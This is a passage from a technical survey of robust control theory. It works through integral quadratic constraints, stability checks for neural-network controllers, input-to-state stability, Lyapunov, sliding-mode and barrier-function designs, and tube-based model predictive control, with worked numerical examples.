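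Faster hardware also helps. If a new actuator halves the largest possible delay to 0.05 seconds, |W(p)| falls from 1 to 0.5, and controllers with a guarantee exist again. Moving the plant's unstable pole from 10 to 5 also halves |W(p)|. In an aircraft, this can mean shifting weight forward or adding a tail that pushes down to balance the lift. The X-29's designers accepted instability partly to avoid the weight and drag of such a tail.

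## Integral quadratic constraints for components that are hard to model

Engineers can sometimes restore a control loop's stability guarantee by describing a hard-to-model component more precisely, even without a full model of it. Friction in a joint, for example, varies with temperature, load and wear, but it always opposes the motion and so can only remove energy. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) expresses such a fact as an inequality relating the component's input and output signals, and the stability proof needs no other information about the component.

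### Inequalities in place of models

The output of a saturating actuator, a force v, follows the input command u up to a limit and then stays there. The force has the same sign as the command and never exceeds it in size, so v(u − v) ≥ 0 at every moment. Engineers say such a component lies in the sector from 0 to 1, because the graph of v against u stays between the lines of slope 0 and 1.

The general form of the constraint is

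∫ [û; v̂]\* Π(jω) [û; v̂] dω ≥ 0, over all frequencies ω,

where û and v̂ are the Fourier transforms of the two signals. The matrix Π is the multiplier. A gain of at most 1 corresponds to Π = [1, 0; 0, −1], and the sector from 0 to 1 to Π = [0, 1; 1, −2]. A multiplier can also vary with frequency, which suits a component such as a short delay, since it hardly alters slow signals but can reverse fast ones.

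The lecture *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* dates the problem to 1944, when Lur'e and Postnikov asked which linear systems remain stable in feedback with a given kind of nonlinearity. Vladimir Yakubovich used integral quadratic constraints under that name in the 1970s. In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I*, Megretski and Rantzer (1995) collected constraints from this literature for delays, saturation, periodic gains, slowly varying coefficients and other components. Many older stability tests are special cases of analysis with these constraints. Seiler notes that the constraint for unknown linear dynamics corresponds to the D-scalings of μ-analysis.

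### The stability theorem

The main theorem comes from Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. Let G be the linear part of the loop, which must be stable, and let Δ be the awkward component, which must have finite gain. With negative feedback, v = Δ(u) and u = −Gv. The loop is stable if

1. for every τ between 0 and 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed, meaning that its equations have a unique solution that depends only on past and present inputs;
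2. for every such τ, the scaled component τΔ satisfies the constraint;
3. for some ε > 0, [−G; I]\* Π [−G; I] ≤ −εI at every frequency.

By the third condition, the signals that G allows violate the inequality that Δ always satisfies, so no finite-energy signal can sustain itself in the loop. This alone doesn't rule out signals that grow without limit. The proof therefore starts at τ = 0, where the component is disconnected and the loop is stable because G is. Conditions 2 and 3 bound the loop's gain by the same constant c for every τ. A small-gain argument then extends stability from one value of τ to every value less than 1/(c‖G‖‖Δ‖) away, so finitely many steps reach τ = 1. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, point out that the theorem proves stability over every finite period, although its constraints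 may hold only over infinite time.

An example shows why the constraint must hold along the whole path from τ = 0 to τ = 1. The component v = 2u satisfies v² ≥ 4u². Let G = (s − 1)/(s + 1), which has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so u and v must have equal energy and condition 3 holds. But 1 + 2G = (3s − 1)/(s + 1), so the loop has a mode that grows like e^(t/3). The theorem does not apply because the scaled component 2τu violates the constraint for every τ below 1. The loop becomes unstable at τ = 1/2. For many common constraints, including the gain and sector constraints above, condition 2 holds whenever Δ itself satisfies the constraint.

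### From frequencies to a matrix inequality

Condition 3 covers infinitely many frequencies. The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma replaces them with one matrix inequality. Write the linear part as ẋ = Ax + Bv, u = Cx, with the minus sign of the feedback included in C. For a constant Π, condition 3 holds exactly when some symmetric matrix P satisfies

[AᵀP + PA, PB; BᵀP, 0] + M < 0, where M = [C, 0; 0, I]ᵀ Π [C, 0; 0, I],

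and "< 0" means negative definite. This is a linear matrix inequality in P. If Π varies with frequency, the states of its filters join x.

For G = k/(s + 1) and the sector from 0 to 1, the linear part is ẋ = −x + v with u = −kx, and the inequality is

[−2p, p − k; p − k, −2] < 0.

Choosing p = k makes the matrix diagonal with entries −2k and −2, which proves stability for every positive k. The inequality also means that, as the system runs, 2v(u − v) plus the rate of change of px² is negative. Since 2v(u − v) is never negative, px² must fall until the state reaches zero.

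An engineer who knows several constraints on a component can give each a nonnegative weight and add them. The weights and P both enter the inequality linearly, so a computer can search for them together. Megretski and Rantzer also say that if no set of weights works, some bounded component satisfies every listed constraint and still destabilises the loop. To get a better guarantee, the engineer then has to find another constraint that the real component satisfies.

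### One loop, three certificates

Suppose G = k/(s + 1)³ and the component is a static nonlinearity in the sector from 0 to 1. The range of k for which the theorem guarantees stability depends on how many of these facts about the component the engineer uses.

| Facts used | Constraint | Condition at every frequency | Certified gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain at most 1 | ∫(u² − v²)dt ≥ 0 | magnitude of G below 1 | k < 1 |
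| Sector from 0 to 1 | ∫v(u − v)dt ≥ 0 | Re G > −1 | k < 4 |
| Sector, and static | ∫v(u + qu̇ − v)dt ≥ 0 | Re[(1 + jωq)G] > −1 | k < 8 |

The gain constraint gives the small-gain test. This test must allow for the component v = −u, which also has gain 1 and turns negative feedback into positive feedback, so the loop diverges for k above 1.

The sector constraint excludes that sign reversal. The resulting test is the circle criterion, named for the disk that the Nyquist curve must avoid. For this sector, the disk becomes the half-plane to the left of −1. The real part of 1/(1 + jω)³ has a minimum of −1/4 at ω = 1, so the test certifies every k below 4.

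The Popov criterion also uses the fact that v depends only on the current value of u, through a fixed curve φ. The integral of φ(u)u̇ over time therefore equals the area under the curve between the initial and final values of u. When the loop starts from rest, this area cannot be negative, so the engineer can add it to the constraint with any weight q ≥ 0. With q = 1, the factor 1 + jω cancels one of the three lags in G. The remaining k/(1 + jω)² has its lowest real part, −k/8, at ω = √3, so the test certifies stability for k < 8. No test could certify a higher gain, because the set includes the component v = u, with which the loop oscillates at k = 8.

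The extra range is guaranteed only if the component is static. Suppose it is an actuator with a lag of one second, 1/(s + 1). It satisfies the sector constraint, since ∫v(u − v)dt = ∫v·v̇ dt = v²/2, but it is not static. The loop gain is then k/(s + 1)⁴, which is unstable for k above 4. At k = 6, a gain the Popov test had certified, the oscillation doubles in amplitude about every 6.5 seconds.

Variation with time is just as harmful. Suppose k = 7 and the component repeatedly passes its input unchanged for 1.45 seconds, then blocks it for 0.97 seconds. The component stays within the sector at every moment, yet the oscillation grows by about 14 per cent per switching cycle. The circle criterion does not guarantee stability at this gain.

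In this example, if the loop is stable for every constant gain in the sector, it is also stable for every static nonlinearity in the sector. Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this always holds, and Kalman proposed a narrower version in 1957 that also restricts the slope of the nonlinearity. Both conjectures are false, so checking every constant gain does not, in general, prove stability for the nonlinearities.

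Megretski and Rantzer give an example where another fact about a component extends the guarantee even more. Their loop combines a saturating actuator with the plant s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1). The circle criterion certifies stability for gains up to 8.12, and the Popov criterion for gains up to 8.90. Saturation is also odd and nondecreasing, and a constraint that Zames and Falb derived from these properties proves stability for every positive gain. If the loop also contains a delay of unknown length, the small-gain theorem certifies gains only up to 1.37. Constraints that use an upper bound on the delay can certify higher gains.

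### Neural networks in the loop

A neural network is fully known once training ends, but it may contain thousands of nonlinear functions. According to *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a loop containing a neural network is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has only one neuron. IQC tests, like the upper bound on μ, may therefore fail to prove that a stable loop is stable.

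*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) separates the network's linear operations from its activation functions and puts each activation function in a sector. The function tanh lies in the sector from 0 to 1. If its input stays between −1 and 1, it also lies in the narrower sector from 0.76 to 1, which gives a stronger matrix inequality for testing stability. A second matrix inequality ensures that the inputs stay in the chosen range if the plant's state starts inside a certain ellipsoid, so the guarantee covers only those starting states. Further constraints can represent delays or unmodeled dynamics in the plant.

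Other methods build the test into training. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) follows each step of reinforcement learning with a correction that restores a required stability margin. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) instead train the controller by heuristic search and accept it only if it then passes a separate check, such as a matrix inequality. They also prove that, for one unstable plant with a limited actuator, a nonlinear neural controller achieves a lower cost than any admissible linear controller of finite order.

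The full matrix inequality grows with the number of neurons, which has been a serious obstacle to analyzing large networks. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) split the problem so that the main inequality depends only on the plant and the last two layers, while a faster calculation handles the earlier layers. Using a laptop with 16 GB of memory, they bounded how strongly a change in the disturbance can affect the output. A smaller bound guarantees that the output is less sensitive to such changes.

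| Loop | Full inequality | Reduced test | Small-gain test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-state plant, 60 layers of 50 neurons | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking, four states, two layers of 256 neurons and an output layer of 2 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

Solving the full inequality had already exhausted the available memory at 80 layers. The reduced test handled 250,000 neurons and was almost as accurate where the two could be compared. However, the plants were small and linear, and the only model error in the docking example was an error of up to 5 per cent in the gain of each thruster channel.

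Sectors can also discard too much of what the engineer knows. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) tested this on a pendulum with limited torque and a controller with two states and eight neurons. They measured the area of starting angles and speeds for which they could prove a limit on the effect of disturbances. A matrix inequality with sectors for the sine function and the saturation certified an area of 0.16 in about two seconds. They verified the same controller with a branch-and-bound program, which divides the region into boxes and bounds the actual functions on each box. It certified an area of 8.2, about 51 times as large, in nine minutes.

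In a second test, Junnarkar and colleagues certified stability instead, with an unknown actuator error of up to 25 per cent. The areas were 0.80 for the matrix inequality and 6.0 for branch-and-bound, which took 21 minutes. Both methods described the unknown error by a quadratic constraint, but branch-and-bound kept the exact formulas for the sine and the saturation. Much of the matrix inequality's conservatism therefore came from replacing known functions with inequalities. However, branch-and-bound needs a bounded region, and this loop had only four states.

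### Optimisation algorithms as feedback loops

The same mathematics applies to algorithms that minimise a function f. Gradient descent repeats the step

x_{k+1} = x_k − α∇f(x_k).

A gradient-based optimization algorithm forms a feedback loop with the function f it is optimizing. Seiler describes the algorithm as the controller and the gradient of f as the uncertain plant. In 2016, Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard introduced the use of integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) to analyze such algorithms.

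If the slope of the gradient always lies between m and L, the gradient lies in the sector from m to L around the minimum. With step size α = 2/(m + L), each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (L − m)/(L + m), which is about 0.92 for m = 1 and L = 25. This bound does not depend on the number of variables.

Adding momentum can speed up the algorithm, but a design based on quadratic functions alone may be unsafe. For the same m and L, the "heavy-ball" method

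x_{k+1} = x_k − (1/9)∇f(x_k) + (4/9)(x_k − x_{k−1})

converges on every quadratic function, with the error eventually shrinking by about a third per step. Now let f have one variable and a gradient that is zero at x = 0, with slope 1 for x between 1 and 2 and slope 25 everywhere else. The minimum is at 0, but the method can cycle forever through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12. Quadratic functions correspond to constant gains in the feedback loop, so this is the discrete-time counterpart of the failure of Kalman's conjecture.

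Later work automates and extends such checks. *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) combines the feedback description with a technique for computing an algorithm's exact worst case. *Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (2026) uses linear matrix inequalities to analyse and design algorithms that run over networks. *Online Convex Optimization and Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) covers online optimisation, where the function changes at every step, and derives limits on regret, the accumulated loss relative to the best decisions. The constraint on the gradient replaces the usual assumption that the gradient is bounded, though the basic version of the result still assumes that the set of possible decisions is bounded.

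## Input-to-state stability and robust Lyapunov methods for nonlinear systems

The methods so far start from a linear model and treat whatever doesn't fit it as error. Plants such as robot arms are nonlinear over most of their working range, so engineers often analyse the nonlinear equations directly. Their main tool is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V always decreases as the system runs, the state must approach the target.

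### Stable until disturbed

For a linear system, a proof of stability without disturbances also limits the effect of disturbances. In the car loop without delay, for example, the speed deviation obeys

|v(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|v(0)| + (largest disturbance force)/1000.

Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, derive a bound of this form for every stable linear system and show that nonlinear systems may have none. One of their examples is

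dx/dt = −x + xu.

The state decays to zero from any starting point when u = 0, but with a constant input u = 2 the equation becomes dx/dt = x and the state grows exponentially.

In another of their examples, dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u, a constant input of 1 drives the state from x = 2 to infinity in 0.41 seconds. The state can also grow without bound when the input tends to zero. With u = (3t + 4)/(2t² + 4t + 3), the same system has the solution x = 1 + t. Lecture slides from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) attribute this kind of failure to the x² term, which has no effect when the input is zero but can otherwise outweigh the stabilising linear term.

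### Input-to-state stability

In 1989 Eduardo Sontag turned the two-term bound for linear systems into a definition for nonlinear ones. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if, for every starting state and every bounded input,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|u|),

where sup|u| is the largest size the input reaches. The function β limits the effect of the starting state. It increases with |x(0)| and decays to zero over time. The function γ, called the gain, limits the lasting effect of the input. It is continuous, starts at γ(0) = 0 and increases with the size of the input.

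The system dx/dt = −x³ + u shows both terms. Let c be the cube root of sup|u|. When |x| is greater than c, the term −x³ outweighs the input and |x| decreases. The excess y = |x| − c then shrinks at least as fast as a solution of dy/dt = −y³, which gives

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|/√(1 + 2x(0)²t) + (sup|u|)^(1/3).

After one second, the first term is below 0.71 however large the starting state is. The state therefore ends up within the cube root of the largest input. An input of 8 can hold it at 2, and an input of 0.001 can hold it at 0.1. The ratio of state to input is 0.25 in the first case and 100 in the second, so no single number can describe this system's gain.

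Engineers can usually prove ISS without solving the equations. They look for a Lyapunov function that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + ξ(|u|),

where α and ξ are zero at zero and increasing, and both V and α grow without limit as |x| grows. For dx/dt = −x³ + u, the choice V = x²/2 gives dV/dt = −x⁴ + xu, which is at most ¾(|u|^(4/3) − x⁴). V therefore decreases whenever |x| exceeds |u|^(1/3), the same limit as before. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, cites a 1995 theorem by Sontag and Yuan Wang that every ISS system has such a function.

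The requirement that α grow without limit excludes dx/dt = −x + xu. With V = ln(1 + x²), that system satisfies dV/dt ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²) + 2|u|. The first term never reduces V faster than 2 per second, so a constant input above 1 overcomes it. The system is still integral ISS, a weaker property, and its state tends to zero if the integral of |u| over all time is finite.

The input u can also represent model error. Dashkovskiy and colleagues report that ISS is equivalent to having a stability margin, a function ρ such that the system remains stable under any error no larger than ρ(|x|), even one that varies with time. For example, the system dx/dt = −x³ + u remains stable under any error up to 0.99|x|³, but an error of 2x³ makes it diverge. ISS therefore doesn't guarantee stability under every error that grows with the state.

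### Gains that are functions

Joining two systems that are stable on their own can create an unstable one. Mironchenko gives the example

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁²,  dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Each equation is stable if the other state is zero. But if x₁ and x₂ both start at 2, x₁ reaches infinity after 0.35 seconds, even though x₂ shrinks the whole time. The first system is not ISS with respect to x₂.

If both systems are ISS, each has a gain that limits how strongly the other can affect it. Let γ₁₂ be the gain from x₂ to x₁ and γ₂₁ the gain from x₁ to x₂. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, prove that the loop is ISS if

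γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) < s for every s > 0,

with a small margin that their theorem specifies. The composition of the two gains must be a contraction, so a signal of any size returns smaller after a trip around the loop. With constant gains, this reduces to the linear condition γ₁γ₂ < 1.

For example, take

dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + kx₁³, with k positive.

The gains are γ₁₂(s) = s^(1/3) and γ₂₁(s) = ks³, and their composition is k^(1/3)s, so the theorem proves stability for every k below 1. This limit is exact, because for k above 1 the states can grow together without bound. A test with constant gains would fail for every k, because s^(1/3)/s grows without limit as s approaches zero and ks³/s does so as s increases.

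### Unmodeled dynamics as a subsystem

Jiang and colleagues use the theorem to control plants with dynamics that the engineer can neither measure nor model. They treat these dynamics as an ISS subsystem, so the engineer needs only a bound on its gain. They also include dynamics that are known but so complicated that the engineer prefers to treat them as uncertain.

Suppose the measured part of a plant is dx/dt = u + z, where z comes from hidden dynamics driven by x. The engineer knows only that the hidden part is input-to-state stable with gain at most s³. Linear feedback u = −kx gives the measured part a gain of s/k, so the small-gain condition s³/k < s holds only when s is less than √k. If the hidden part is dz/dt = −z + x³, the loop can diverge when x starts above √k.

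The control u = −x − 2x³ reduces the measured part's gain below (s/2)^(1/3). The composition is then below 0.8s for signals of every size, so the loop is stable from every starting state. Jiang and colleagues call this technique gain assignment and prove that, for certain systems, feedback can produce almost any gain function the designer chooses.

The limit on the hidden part's gain is a prior bound. If the hidden part is actually dz/dt = −z + 3x³, the same controller stabilizes the system near zero, but the state can diverge when x starts above 1.

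With some unmodeled dynamics, no controller can stabilize the system from every starting state. *Stabilization in Spite of Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (Praly and Wang, 1996) studies unmodeled dynamics that respond to the control and add their output to it. Praly and Wang construct an example in which this output can eventually cancel all but a bounded part of the control, and prove that no control signal can bring the state to zero from far away. When the gain of the unmodeled dynamics is small enough, they can design a controller, but their first design uses very high feedback gain. They warn that this may be unsuitable if the plant also has saturating actuators, measurement noise or unmodeled dynamics that enter elsewhere. Their second design uses high gain differently but requires more prior knowledge of the unmodeled dynamics.

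### Control Lyapunov functions

A designer can also choose V first and then look for a controller that makes it decrease. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with one input, dV/dt = a + bu, where a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g. V is a control Lyapunov function if a is negative at every state other than the target where b = 0, since the control can't change V there. Sontag's formula

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, with u = 0 where b = 0,

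then gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target.

A robust control Lyapunov function meets the stricter condition that, at each state away from the target or outside a small region around it, a single u makes V decrease for every error in the uncertainty set. Dashkovskiy and colleagues describe a version for ISS, in which V may increase by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

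Making V decrease on the nominal model does not guarantee stability on the real plant, especially if the controller cancels part of the plant's dynamics. For dx/dt = x³ + u, the control u = −x³ − x gives the stable linear system dx/dt = −x. If the actuator delivers only 90 per cent of the command, the system becomes dx/dt = 0.1x³ − 0.9x, which diverges when |x| starts above 3. The control u = −2x³ − x dominates the cubic term instead of cancelling it, and it stabilizes the system with any actuator that delivers at least half the command. *CLF Based Designs with Robustness to Dynamic Input Uncertainties*, by Jankovic, Sepulchre and Kokotovic, warns about such cancellation and modifies Sontag's formula to obtain a controller that tolerates both gain errors and unmodeled dynamics at the input.

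### Errors that enter where the control does

An error is matched if it enters the plant through the same channel as the control, as an unknown force on a motor-driven joint does. Suppose dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + δ), with |δ| ≤ ρ(x), and the designer already has a controller ψ(x) and a function V that work without the error. Lyapunov redesign adds a correction:

u = ψ(x) − ρ(x) sign(b).

In dV/dt, the error contributes at most ρ|b| and the correction contributes −ρ|b|, so V decreases at least as fast as it would with neither. If the error can also grow with the correction, by up to k times the correction's size, the designer divides the correction by 1 − k. This requires k < 1, because at k = 1 the error could cancel the correction completely.

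Dastranj and Mattila (2025), in *Inertia Partitioning Modular Robust Control Framework for Reconfigurable Multibody Systems*, use a similar structure for a manipulator with three degrees of freedom, combining a model-based term, linear feedback and a robust correction. Their analysis shows that the tracking error stays bounded if the uncertainty and disturbances are bounded, and they tested the controller in simulation.

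Sliding mode control uses a switching correction to force the state onto a chosen surface. Take a unit mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = u + f, with |f| ≤ L.

A textbook chapter on sliding mode control, *Introduction*, defines the sliding variable σ = x₂ + cx₁, with c > 0, and uses V = σ²/2 to show that the control can drive σ to zero in finite time. One suitable control is u = −cx₂ − (L + η) sign(σ), where L bounds the disturbance and η > 0. It gives dV/dt ≤ −η|σ|, so σ reaches zero within |σ(0)|/η seconds. From then on dx₁/dt = −cx₁, so the position x₁ decays exponentially for any disturbance within that bound.

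If the disturbance exceeds its limit, this property can disappear. With L = 1 and η = 0.5, a constant force of 2 makes a positive σ grow without bound at 0.5 per second. Adding a linear term −Kσ to the control would hold σ at 0.5/K instead.

An ideal switch would also have to reverse the actuator instantly. Real actuators lag, so the state chatters across the surface, which wears out the hardware and can excite vibrations. Designers often replace the switch with a steep slope in a thin layer around σ = 0. If the correction of 1.5 changes linearly over a layer of half-width 0.01, the feedback gain on σ is 150. Near the surface, σ then behaves like the integrator from the section on H-infinity design, so a controller that tolerates large matched forces can tolerate a delay of only π/(2 × 150), or about 0.01 seconds.

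### Errors that enter elsewhere

*Classic Sliding Mode Control* (2017) calls disturbances unmatched if they enter through a different channel from the control. Suppose the first equation for the mass becomes dx₁/dt = x₂ + δ, perhaps because the mass rests on a moving platform. Holding σ at zero now gives dx₁/dt = −cx₁ + δ, so the position is only guaranteed to end up within max|δ|/c of the target. The control changes x₁ only through x₂, so it can't cancel δ directly.

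The same difficulty appears in any Lyapunov design. At states where b = 0, the control has no influence on V, so V must decrease there despite the error. The amount of error the design tolerates at those states depends on the plant and the choice of V, and a poor choice can make it very small.

Backstepping overcomes some of these problems by working through the plant one equation at a time. In the example, the designer first treats x₂ as if it were the control for x₁ and finds a robust law x₂ = k(x₁). The real control then drives x₂ towards k(x₁). To show that the full system is ISS, Dashkovskiy and colleagues use the function V = W(x₁) + ½(x₂ − k(x₁))², where W is a Lyapunov function for the first step. The method works only if the equations form a suitable chain, and it can't handle every unmatched error. If δ can equal −x₂, the control may lose all influence over x₁.

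### Barrier functions

Sometimes the requirement is only that the state stay within a safe set, as when a robot must stay in a corridor. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must ensure that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may move towards the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer and can't cross it. In practice, a computer takes the command from an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this inequality.

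An actuator error of size d can reduce dh/dt by up to yd, where y = |∇h·g| measures how strongly the control affects h. Input-to-state-safe barrier functions therefore require dh/dt to exceed −α(h) by a margin proportional to y². Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a linear term, so the margin becomes γ₁y + γ₂y². The smallest possible value of γ₁y + γ₂y² − yd is zero if d ≤ γ₁ and −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂) otherwise. With α(h) = h, this gives the guarantee

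h ≥ −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂) when d > γ₁,

while errors up to γ₁ leave the original safe set intact. The table shows the lowest value of h that each type of margin allows, for a state that starts in the safe set.

| Actuator error d | Margin y | Margin y² | Margin y + y² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | no guarantee | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | no guarantee | −2.25 | −1 |

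Nanayakkara and colleagues extend this result to controllers that use an estimate of the state. If the estimate is wrong by up to δ and the control changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the state, the estimation error acts like an actuator error of at most d = ℓδ. With ℓ = 4 and the margin y + y², the original safe set remains certified for estimation errors up to 0.25. At an error of 0.5, the certified set expands to h ≥ −0.25.

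Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always help, because they can make the controller too cautious or make it react more sharply, which increases ℓ. In simulations of a robot in a corridor, Nanayakkara and colleagues shifted the estimate so that the robot appeared safer than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at errors as small as 0.1, and an input-to-state-safe one reduced the violations but didn't prevent them. The robust version kept the robot inside the corridor for errors up to a threshold. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the centre and hardly followed its intended path.

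An earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier function, needs a bound on the estimation error to compute a control. The robust version needs the bound only to calculate which set is safe. Without limits on the control, the robust version also exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, but real actuators have limits, and the required control may exceed them.

### Finding the bound and the Lyapunov function

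An ISS guarantee covers disturbances of every size, and the engineer needs a prior bound only to calculate how far the state can move. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as disturbances grow, whereas the linear guarantees of earlier sections are proved for a fixed uncertainty set and do not cover any plant outside it. However, the gain γ comes from the model, so the calculated limit may be wrong if the real plant has a different gain, or an error that grows faster with the state than the stability margin allows. Adaptive laws, which a later section covers, are designed to estimate some of the unknown quantities during operation.

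The engineer also needs a Lyapunov function. For a stable linear system dx/dt = Ax, a computer can find V = xᵀPx by solving the linear matrix inequality AᵀP + PA < 0. Sontag and Wang proved that every ISS system has a suitable V, but their theorem gives no practical way to find it. Mironchenko wrote in 2024 that no general method existed for nonlinear systems, and that direct construction was rarely feasible for large ones. With the small-gain theorem, engineers can find a function for each component and combine them into one for the whole network if the gains satisfy a small-gain condition.

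## Robust and tube-based model predictive control

Lyapunov and barrier-function controllers compute each command from the current state alone, so an actuator with limited strength may be unable to correct a deviation that an earlier command would have prevented. Model predictive control (MPC) instead plans ahead at each time step. The controller measures the state and uses the nominal model to find the best sequence of inputs over the next N steps, called the horizon, within limits on the states and inputs. It applies only the first input, then measures the state and plans again.

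A plant with one state is enough to show how this can fail and how to repair it:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1.

Here x⁺ is the state one step later and w is a disturbance. Without control, a deviation grows by 20 per cent per step.

### How a small disturbance defeats a plan

Suppose the process earns more money the closer x is to 1. An MPC controller that ignores disturbances will drive the state to 1 and hold it there with u = −0.2. A disturbance of 0.01 then moves the state to 1.01, which breaks the limit. The next optimisation has no solution because its starting state violates a constraint, so the computer returns no input, although u = −1 would bring the state down to 0.21.

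Other plans are less sensitive to disturbances. If the controller minimizes the sum of x² + u² over a long horizon, the first input is about −0.79x, which moves the state from 1 to 0.41. The state then stays within its limits for any disturbance up to 0.59, even though the designer did not account for disturbances. Control engineers call this inherent robustness.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost and polyhedral constraints is inherently robust. Some nonlinear MPC designs are destabilised by arbitrarily small disturbances. Grim, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, constructed such cases using either state constraints or a short horizon with a constraint on the final state. In these examples, the optimiser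 can always find a plan, but tiny disturbances stop the state from settling at its target.

One possible cause, listed in *Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković, 2016), is that the optimal control law can be discontinuous even when the plant is continuous. For example, a robot that takes the shorter way round an obstacle changes its command abruptly at the centre line, and small pushes there could keep it switching between the two routes.

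Inherent robustness also covers only sufficiently small disturbances, and the general theorems rarely give a size limit. Rawlings (2025) remarks that every control system fails under large disturbances, and gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. Falugi and Mayne point out that, for unmodeled dynamics, the standard theory likewise proves that a loop tolerates some error but not how much. They instead specify the amount first and design an MPC controller to tolerate it, which succeeds if the resulting optimisation problem has a solution.

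### Planning against every disturbance

Min-max MPC selects the plan with the lowest worst-case cost among those that respect the limits under every disturbance in the assumed set. In its simplest form, the plan is one fixed sequence of inputs. If |w| ≤ 0.1, disturbances can move the state by up to 0.5(1.2ᵏ − 1) to either side of its predicted value after k steps. At seven steps this is 1.29, so the possible states no longer fit between −1 and 1, and no fixed sequence of seven or more inputs can respect the limits under every disturbance. Disturbances do not accumulate this way in the real loop, because the controller measures the state and corrects it at every step.

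A better plan would consist of policies, rules that give an input for each state that might arise. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) describes the search for such policies as usually prohibitively difficult. For a linear plant with convex limits, it is enough to consider the extreme disturbances, here +0.1 and −0.1, but a 20-step horizon still has about a million sequences of these extremes.

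Engineers therefore search a smaller family of policies. One option is to make each input a constant plus a linear function of past disturbances, which makes the search a convex problem. The tube method simplifies the problem further by fixing the feedback in advance, so the computer only has to plan for the nominal model.

### A tube around the nominal plan

The standard version comes from Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. Write the state as x = z + e, where z follows the nominal model z⁺ = 1.2z + v and e is the error that disturbances cause. Let the control be u = v − 0.7e. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

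e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

If |w| ≤ 0.1 and |e| ≤ 0.2, then the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in magnitude. An error that starts within 0.2 therefore stays within 0.2. A set with this property is called robustly invariant. Placing the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 around each nominal state gives a tube that always contains the real state.

The planner has to leave room for the tube, so it works with tightened constraints:

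- the nominal state must satisfy |z| ≤ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- the nominal input must satisfy |v| ≤ 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86.

The same construction works for a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with many states and disturbances w in a set W. The feedback is u = v + Ke, where v is the nominal input and e is the deviation from the nominal state. The engineer finds a set R such that (A + BK)e + w lies in R for every e in R and every w in W. The nominal state must then stay far enough inside the permitted set for R to fit around it, and the nominal input must leave enough room for the correction Ke.

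At each step the computer chooses the nominal inputs and the nominal starting state z₀, which may be any permitted point within 0.2 of the measured state. Once the real state is within 0.2 of the target, the computer can set z₀ to zero and let the feedback alone control the plant. The engineer computes the tube beforehand, so at each step the computer solves a standard quadratic program, which Raković and Mayne describe as only marginally harder than the one for a plant without disturbances.

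The guarantee reduces performance. For the process that earns more near x = 1, the tube planner holds the nominal state at 0.8, and the real state can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. *Robust Estimation, Prediction and Control with Linear Dynamics and Generic Costs* reports a similar trade-off in 100 simulated runs past obstacles, using an uncertainty set learned from data. The robust planner scored lower on average than one that relied on its best estimate, but it never collided, while the other collided in 4 per cent of the runs.

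### Why a plan always remains

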